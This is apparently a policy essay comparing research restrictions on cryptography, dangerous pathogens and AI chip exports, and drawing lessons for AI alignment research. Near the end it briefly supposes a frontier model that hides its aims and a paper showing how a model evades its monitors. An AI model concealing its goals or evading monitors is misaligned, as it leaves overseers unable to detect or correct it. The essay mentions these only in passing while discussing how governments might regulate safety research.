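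In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this research. He warned that its journals and a symposium planned for October might violate the arms-export rules, which treated cryptography as a weapon and covered technical information as well as equipment. He wrote as a private member and didn't mention his employer. At MIT, the inventors of RSA stopped mailing out their paper until lawyers had reviewed the matter. At Stanford, a university lawyer told Hellman that he could withstand a court case better than his students could, so Hellman presented two students' papers himself at the symposium while the students stood beside him.

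The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The government prosecuted nobody, and in May 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised the White House that applying the export rules to academic cryptographers would be unconstitutional. That year the government also put a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, forbidding him to discuss it. It withdrew the order within months, after his university and the press protested.

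Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director in the month of Meyer's letter, wanted power over cryptography similar to the government's power over nuclear research. Congress never granted it, so he tried persuasion. At his urging, the American Council on Education convened a panel, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. Some authors sent in their papers, and the NSA objected to few of them.

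One person can defeat a voluntary system. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman in 1977. Xerox agreed, but an outside reader already had a copy and passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

### The Clipper chip, Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of the controls

By the 1990s, the NSA was mainly concerned about software that ordinary people could buy. The government made it easy for companies to export mass-market products only if their encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key is about 65,000 times easier to guess than a DES key. In 1995, a student in France found a 40-bit key in eight days using computers at research institutions.

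In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, a chip called Clipper that the NSA had designed for telephones. It used 80-bit keys, much stronger than those of DES, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside the government wanted a phone whose key the government held, and the plan had effectively been abandoned by 1996.

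In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and it told him that he needed an arms-export license. He challenged the export rules in court in 1995. A federal judge ruled that computer code is speech and that the government couldn't require a license before someone published it. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the Commerce Department loosened the rules, so the courts never gave Bernstein a final ruling on the old ones. Under the new rules, companies could sell retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption code online after notifying the government.

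Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government, but commercial pressure was probably stronger. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American software firms didn't want to sell a deliberately weak version abroad. They also had competitors, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. The NSA had no equivalent of the "restricted data" category, which made nuclear information secret from the moment it was created. Using cryptography also took no mines or reactors, so anyone with a computer could use a method once it was published in a journal.

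The export controls gave foreign firms an opportunity and may have helped them catch up. This is some evidence on racing, though the race was commercial. The controls also made Americans less safe. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules ended, researchers found that many websites, including the NSA's own, still accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could exploit this.

### What AI companies found in 2026

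On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography uses new codes that should withstand quantum computers, future machines that could solve the mathematical problems behind today's public-key systems. The agency also gave a new reason to hurry, announcing that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (press release reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It added that foreign adversaries already collect encrypted material in the hope of reading it later.

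In a calmer second statement that day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but no immediate threat. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

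The agency's practical response was to accelerate an existing program. President Trump had signed an order on post-quantum cryptography in June, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's own timetable had a deadline on 1 January. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, operators were told in the new guidance to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use. Allison's Model II, in which organizations meet new problems with existing routines, would predict much the same response.

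OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common codes. Both now plan to move their systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

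They explained that the weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The advice is therefore to replace the codes, because they can't be patched the way a programming mistake could. Two companies found the weaknesses independently, which is also worrying because a third could presumably do so too.

Neither the government nor the companies have named the vulnerable codes. The clues point to public-key systems, which let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a key and let a browser check that a website is genuine. Most of these systems use either RSA or a newer method, elliptic-curve cryptography. The privacy expert Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the clues, which vary in quality:

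- Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, a large internet company whose staff received a briefing. He advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness may be in common 256-bit elliptic curves.
- Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source he considers reliable that researchers had "broken" one of those curves. Cryptographers use that word for any attack that does better than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out in practice.

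None of these clues concerns the ciphers that scramble the messages themselves, such as AES, which replaced DES. The post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, and the companies state that the findings don't affect them. Some people were confused about this because Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind those standards on 30 November. Outside cryptographers found that research interesting but no threat to anything in use. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

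The warnings still caused a lot of alarm, and Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) takes its title from a remark by a US official. Soghoian worries that organizations will rush the upgrade and break important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was exploiting them. Nobody without clearance can tell, but the history of DES shows that the agency is willing to keep an attack secret for many years.

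### The reported pause

The claim that the government asked companies to stop some research rests mostly on unnamed sources. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This frightened the NSA, partly because China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause. VandeHei names no source for this and couldn't establish whether all the companies complied.

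Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and both said Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November. Anthropic's publication of 30 November is hard to reconcile with a complete pause. Perhaps the company had finished that research earlier, or the request covered only attacks on codes now in use.

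The same two people said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on this kind of research. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, AI would give commercial users less help finding weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

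Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming this on the record. He said on a podcast that code-breaking research was a special case, and that who sees what and when was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". That supports the claim that the government was directing some of this work, but he didn't describe a pause.

The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). It said it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies who target their "models, research, and people", according to the longer version of the statement in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). But the agency didn't say whether it had asked for a pause, as *NSA is teaming up with AI companies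 to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted. An agency that had paused one narrow line of research could truthfully say that it wasn't slowing technology in general. The administration probably did make the request, but it is much less clear how fully the companies complied.

### Why companies might agree when academics had not

If the reports are right, the NSA achieved more with a private request in 2026 than Inman did in years of public persuasion, probably mainly because it had so few people to ask. The research used unreleased models that only a handful of companies have, and further progress would take a great deal of computing power, whereas a cryptographer in 1977 needed little more than paper. Companies also routinely keep research secret, while academics build careers by publishing.

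The companies had their own reasons to agree. They had gone to the government first, their systems depend on the vulnerable codes, and they want the goodwill of an agency that tests their models before release. Even outside experts now have an incentive to keep quiet, whereas the NSA had little of that kind to offer Hellman. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the biggest event of their careers if they talk.

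This arrangement doesn't fit securitization theory neatly, because the only audience that had to agree was the management of three companies, and the public heard about the threat months later.

But the secret lasted only from the summer to December, and the proposed rules suggest that the NSA doesn't think a request will be enough. The "first look" is a version of Inman's review before publication, and a compulsory version could bring back Bernstein's argument about free speech. Many of the companies' experts are foreigners, and one of Reuters' sources said some could lose access to their own work under the rules. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. OpenAI and Anthropic seem somewhat sympathetic to this view. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument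 that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The pause has already created some pressure to resume. One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison is loose, because a pause in cryptography doesn't slow a company's other work, but this kind of comparison leads to racing. One of the two sources, Reuters doesn't specify which, also said that leading American firms were at a virtual standstill just when attention was on possible weaknesses in older codes. If that is true, the pause held back defensive security research. No public evidence shows that it held back alignment research.

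### Whether this is a precedent for alignment

People who want AI companies to pause when alignment is in doubt can take some encouragement from this episode. Three fierce competitors reportedly stopped work on a dangerous ability at about the same time, without a new law and despite Chinese competition, so it would be hard to argue now that such a pause is impossible.

But the NSA's reasons had little to do with alignment. It feared that a rival state would steal the results, and its reported plan is to let people with clearances continue the research, with the NSA getting first access. Restricting research this way would not make an AI system less likely to act against its developers' wishes. The NSA also understood the danger unusually well because it breaks codes itself, but it has no comparable experience in judging whether a model has hidden aims.

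The cryptography pause also had a natural end. Once the world has moved to post-quantum codes, the weaknesses will matter much less, except for messages that somebody has already recorded. Nobody has a comparable replacement for a misaligned model, so officials would find it harder to say when an alignment pause could end. The companies also gave up little income by agreeing to the cryptography pause, because few customers pay for new attacks on encryption.

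A better test would be a quiet request to stop using AI agents to develop their successors. That work is also concentrated in a few companies, so the NSA or another agency would know whom to ask. But the companies rely on it to stay ahead of one another, so complying would hurt them far more than this request did.

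## Biological research after the 2001 anthrax letters

The evidence from biology is better than the evidence from cryptography, where nobody counted the papers that NSA pressure prevented. After 2001, the US government tightened its rules on dangerous germs while spending far more on studying them, and researchers later tried to measure the effects.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organizations in New York and Florida. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that often kills people who inhale the spores. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught it and five of them died, and another 10,000 people whom officials considered at risk took antibiotics. Governments had made anthrax weapons before, but this time an unknown person had produced very pure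 spores and sent them by ordinary mail.

### The select-agent rules

The government already kept a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents. It had drawn up the list after an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a fake letterhead to order plague bacteria in 1995. No law prevented him from owning the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. From 1997, laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a select agent, but not if they merely kept one. So when the FBI asked in 2001 for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) probably gave it an incomplete one. Morse (2015), who co-chaired the committee behind the 1997 rules, tells this history in *Pathogen Security*.

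President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, about three weeks after the first case became public. The Act made possessing a biological agent without a peaceful reason punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, and people whom a court had committed to a mental institution. The ban also covered citizens of countries that the United States considered sponsors of terrorism, unless they were US permanent residents.

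The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 added requirements that every laboratory holding a select agent register with the government and undergo inspections, and that each person with access undergo a security check with fingerprints. By the end of 2012 the government had registered more than 400 facilities and approved 13,171 people. Prosecutors used the new powers early. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who faced prison for saving anthrax samples he should have destroyed.

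The American response looks like securitization, with a threat, an audience in Congress and exceptional measures within weeks. Germany, which had only hoaxes, passed no new biosecurity law and continued to treat bioterrorism mainly as a public health problem. But the American laws only controlled who could possess a pathogen and did not restrict what scientists could publish about it.

### Where the money went

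The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund much of America's medical research, and one of them, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), received most of the new research money. The first column of figures below comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, and the rest from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

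| Fiscal year | All federal biodefense ($ billion) | NIAID biodefense ($ million) | NIAID other research ($ million) | NIAID biodefense grants | NIAID other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 7.2 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 (both grant counts estimated) |

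The federal totals for 2004 and 2005 include $3.4 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines over several years. Spending then settled at $6.7 billion in 2006, $6.2 billion in 2007 and an estimated $6.5 billion in 2008. Less than 2 percent of the money went to preventing states and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

### The microbiologists' letter of 2005

On 4 March 2005, *Science* published Altman, Bassler and colleagues' *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, addressed to the director of NIH. The 758 signatories had all received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology, or had helped award them. They complained that biodefense was taking money from research that mattered more to public health.

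Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist who organized the letter, had compared NIH's grant records from before and after the policy change. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, research on bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had increased fifteenfold since 2001, while grants for other microbial research had fallen by 27 to 41 percent. UCSF, where several signatories worked, reported in 2005 that the largest fall was in grants for model microorganisms with no biodefense use, which scientists study to learn how microbes in general work.

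NIAID replied on 17 March that the biodefense money was new. The administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research, and if NIH hadn't received it, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have. NIAID's budget for everything else had grown by more than half between 2000 and 2005. Some of the biodefense money paid for work on ordinary diseases such as tuberculosis and salmonella.

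The agency also criticized Ebright's method. He had counted grants from only four review panels, while the number of panels reviewing NIAID's grants in bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30. He had searched grant summaries for the names of diseases, but some summaries that mention plague don't describe research on it. He had also compared a five-year period with one that was eight months shorter.

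The shorter period can't explain the whole decline, because a steady flow of grants would have produced an apparent fall of only about 13 percent. The choice of panels is a more serious problem. NIAID showed that its total number of bacterial physiology grants rose sharply once the biodefense money arrived. But that total seems to include biodefense grants, so it doesn't show whether basic research on other microbes shrank.

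NIAID's own figures show that its other grants fell by about 6 percent between 2003 and 2005, while its biodefense grants rose by 81 percent. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant in a budget that had stopped growing. So NIAID was right that nobody had cut the budget for other research, but a researcher who studied a harmless bacterium could still have found it harder to get a grant. In response to its own question about whether it was concerned that scientists might be leaving other fields for biodefense, NIAID said that fields change as science evolves, and it didn't deny that scientists were leaving. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that 77 of NIH's own scientists joined the criticism.

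*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) puts civilian biodefense funding at $78.8 billion for 2001 to 2014, including the 2014 request. About 82 percent of the money counted as biodefense was for programs that also had other goals, such as preparing hospitals for disasters.

### Papers per million dollars

The letter was about money, but the security rules could also harm research. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs of this by comparing research on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002. They left out papers that the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't a select agent, as a control. They took funding figures from two databases of federal grants, and telephoned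 researchers to check whether the results matched their experience.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarize this as a two- to fivefold rise in the cost of select-agent research. But the cost of *Klebsiella* papers rose too, presumably for reasons unrelated to the rules. Dividing by that increase leaves about a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola.

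Even these smaller figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Dias and colleagues couldn't match particular grants to particular papers. Morse adds that they didn't consider what kind of research each grant paid for, or the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal studies in secure laboratories. NIAID's biodefense budget also grew nearly fortyfold in four years, and a field that gets so much money so fast will probably produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules. Some of the money was meant to produce vaccines and drugs rather than papers.

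The field grew by most other measures. Dias and colleagues found more papers each year, more authors and more institutions working together, and military laboratories collaborated more with others. Research did not become concentrated in a few "gatekeeper" institutions, although they had expected it to. More authors left the field than before, though Morse suggests that some were graduate students who had finished their degrees.

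The results on foreign collaboration are harder to interpret. Papers with both American and foreign coauthors became more common for Ebola but rarer for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred only in research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, where the rules should have mattered least. The laws may have scared people away from the whole subject, or the decline may have had another cause. Researchers told Dias and colleagues that the rules had made their foreign partnerships slower and more tedious, especially when they needed to exchange samples with laboratories abroad, but hadn't ended them.

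Morse also cites a survey of select-agent researchers from 2004 and 2005. More than 20 percent said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 percent said they had used research money to pay for security upgrades, which directly crowded out research. A count of published papers also misses projects that nobody started. Berger (2018), in *Opportunity Cost Case Studies*, lists abandoned research and lost training among the possible harms of such rules. Still, in a later survey, 93 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

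### The suspect worked in biodefense

Attribution, or establishing who or what carried out an attack, took much longer than legislation. The anthrax letters bore the date of the 11 September attacks and Islamist slogans, and in the early years investigators didn't know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person had sent them. Their interest in Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom they later cleared, became widely known in 2002. In 2007 genetic tests led them to a single flask at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had created its contents. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

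The Justice Department concluded that Ivins had acted alone. His vaccine program was failing, and he feared that the Army would end it. The department notes that the program was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the attacks. The case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but didn't rule out others, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The department had other evidence, including Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory just before each mailing.

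If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, mailed the letters, the worst biological attack in modern American history came from inside the defense program. The government responded to the attack by building more laboratories for dangerous germs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of laboratories with the highest level of containment had risen from 5 before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. No agency was responsible for tracking the expansion or assessing its total risk. Each new laboratory gave more people access to dangerous germs, and vetting doesn't catch everyone. Ivins still had an office at the Army laboratory in November 2007, more than five years after Congress required security checks. The government later tightened the rules for 13 of the most dangerous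 agents, adding ongoing assessments of staff and yearly briefings on insider threats.

The nearest equivalent to alignment here is laboratory safety, and the response had mixed effects on it. The rules required training, safety plans and inspections, but the funding increased the number of places where an accident could happen. Between 2004 and 2010 the government received 727 reports of lost or released select agents, including 639 of releases and none of theft. The rules may have deterred thieves, but accidents were more common.

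This case offers less evidence about racing between countries. The 2005 letter warned that breakthroughs might move abroad, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that knowledge from biodefense research can often also help make weapons, so a rival might mistake defensive research for a weapons program. Neither statement is evidence that another country sped up its work.

### The bird flu papers

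In 2011 two research groups with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu that can kill humans. Each group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, recommended publishing the conclusions without details that could help someone copy the work.

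The journals agreed in principle, provided that the government found a way to share the details with scientists who needed them, as Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported. The government had no such system. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication. In March the board reconsidered and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections.

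NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers didn't seem to show how to make a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. Knowing the mutations might help officials watch for a natural pandemic, and withholding them could damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to someone who meant harm and doubted that health officials could use the results soon.

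The board had new information, so it did not reverse its position simply because of pressure. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings. The board also said that officials should identify the risks of such findings early in a project, not when a paper is ready to print.

### What carries over to alignment research

Alignment researchers, like select-agent researchers, often need the dangerous thing itself. Someone studying whether a frontier model hides its aims may need its weights, as an anthrax researcher may need live bacteria. If officials restricted weights the way they restricted anthrax, funding and publications could rise even as each result took longer and cost more. University researchers might have to pay for security out of their research money. A rule like the PATRIOT Act's would shut out some foreigners completely, even if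 everyone else collaborated well.

The bird flu problem could also recur in AI research. A paper showing how a model evades its monitors would help developers improve the monitors, but it would also help anyone who wanted a model to evade them. Without a trusted way to share such a paper privately, officials could only publish or suppress it.

Whether alignment researchers get funding would depend on how officials define "AI security." NIAID defined biodefense broadly enough to pay for research on tuberculosis, and officials could likewise include alignment in AI security. If they defined it as only guarding model weights and catching spies, alignment researchers would face the restrictions but not receive the funding.

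Alignment research is also easier to crowd out than microbiology was. NIAID already had a $2 billion budget for other research in 2001, and Congress added the biodefense money on top. Governments spend far less than that on alignment, and AI companies do much of the work. A company can't add experienced researchers or advanced chips as quickly as Congress can add money, so in a crisis it would probably take them from other teams.

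Controls on weights might also work better than controls on germs, because people with some training can collect many select agents from nature but not a frontier model's weights. The same controls would shut out honest researchers more thoroughly, leaving them to study only the models that companies had released openly.

Dias and colleagues could look for these effects only because public databases already recorded grants and papers, and because they could use *Klebsiella* as a comparison. A similar study of AI would require records from before the crisis showing who does alignment research, who funds it and which models the researchers can use.

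## Export controls on AI chips, and China's response

Export controls restrict what may leave the United States, and since 2022 the government has relied on them heavily to slow Chinese AI. If a large population of AI agents appeared suddenly, officials would probably use export controls early, because the office, forms and penalties already exist.

### How the licensing office works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's control list covers items with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and what the buyer plans to do with it. An exporter can need a license even for an unlisted item if it is going to a weapons program.

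According to Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the bureau has nine days to approve a license application, signal a denial, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy can each review it and have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes up through three committees, the last made up of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president. Everything before the president's decision has to finish within 90 days, though the time spent on some requests for information doesn't count.

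The Bureau of Industry and Security handled about 30,500 license applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. That average covers only the applications it processed. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that licensing officers had orders early that year to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted months.

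Officials visit buyers to check whether goods went where the exporter said they would. They made 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped. The bureau is small for the job. GAO found that it had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

When a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Permanent residents are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. In 2019, about 4 percent of the applications the bureau reviewed were for deemed exports. Of those 1,320 applications, 44 percent concerned Chinese nationals.

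Export controls work best for objects that officials can count. A server has a serial number and a shipping document, and an inspector can go to Kuala Lumpur and see whether it is still in its rack. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so there may be no sign that it was taken. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. It would fit on a single disk, and a 10-gigabit connection could send it abroad in about 40 minutes. Remote services are also difficult to control, because a company in Beijing that rents computing time in Malaysia doesn't receive any goods.

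### The satellite precedent

In March 1999 the US government moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list, which put them in the same legal class as tanks and missiles. Congress had ordered the move because two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had allegedly helped China work out why Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed. The same knowledge could have improved Chinese missiles. By December 2000 many people disputed the allegations, and lawmakers were considering reversing some of the restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000).

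The American share of world satellite manufacturing fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports a fall from 83 to 50 percent, apparently because it counts only commercial communications satellites. In the first years after the change, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American export rules. The French company Alcatel announced a satellite with no parts covered by those rules and doubled its market share to more than 20 percent by 2004. China developed its own satellite platform and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

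*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) argues that the arms-export rules, known as ITAR, get too much of the blame for the decline in the American share. By 2013 that share had reached a record 69 percent, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The industry counts revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites in the 1996–98 figure were also ordered under munitions rules. The decline also coincided with the collapse of the telecommunications boom. The most profitable "ITAR-free" satellite turned out to contain American parts whose makers had neglected to get licenses.

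Hoffner is persuasive on market share, but companies did lose business. In a 2007 government study, they reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over about four years because of licensing problems, equal to 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales. These studies measured what the controls cost American firms, but not how much the controls slowed China, which was their purpose. Hoffner lists that as a subject for future research, and the debate about AI chips has a similar gap.

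### Four years of chip rules

In October 2022 the bureau began requiring licenses to send the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, responded by selling China slower versions that fell just under the limits. The bureau tightened the limits a year later. It also extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a license wherever they took delivery.

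In its last week, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. The rule also created a control on "closed" model weights, those the developer has not published, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Cloud companies would have had to help enforce the rule. They were supposed to ask customers who trained a model on their servers whether they meant to export it, because the cloud companies could share responsibility for a violation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

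Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. This left some confusion about which older requirements still applied. Quartz reported that Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The bureau didn't respond until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the license requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad had been in force all along, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

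Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and that summer it let sales resume. After a summit with President Xi later that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20 by the measure the export rules use. In January 2026 the bureau began judging H200 license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States, and safeguards covering the buyer and remote users.

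Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, then pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, although the bureau's annual report takes credit for ending the "rubber-stamping" of licenses. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October. In November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

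Officials have also used the controls to bargain. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, to protect national security. In November it suspended that rule, and in return China suspended sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers need. Such quick reversals make the controls hard for anyone to plan around. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* gives the terms of the exchange.

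### The rule on remote access

The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is an attempt to deal with rented computing by controlling chips. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

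An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several linked data centers. The rule also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or risk losing future shipments. The bureau now also requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because smugglers have used Southeast Asia as a route, and for Brazil. American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

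The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on the weights of frontier models. The United States never enforced that control during the short time it existed.

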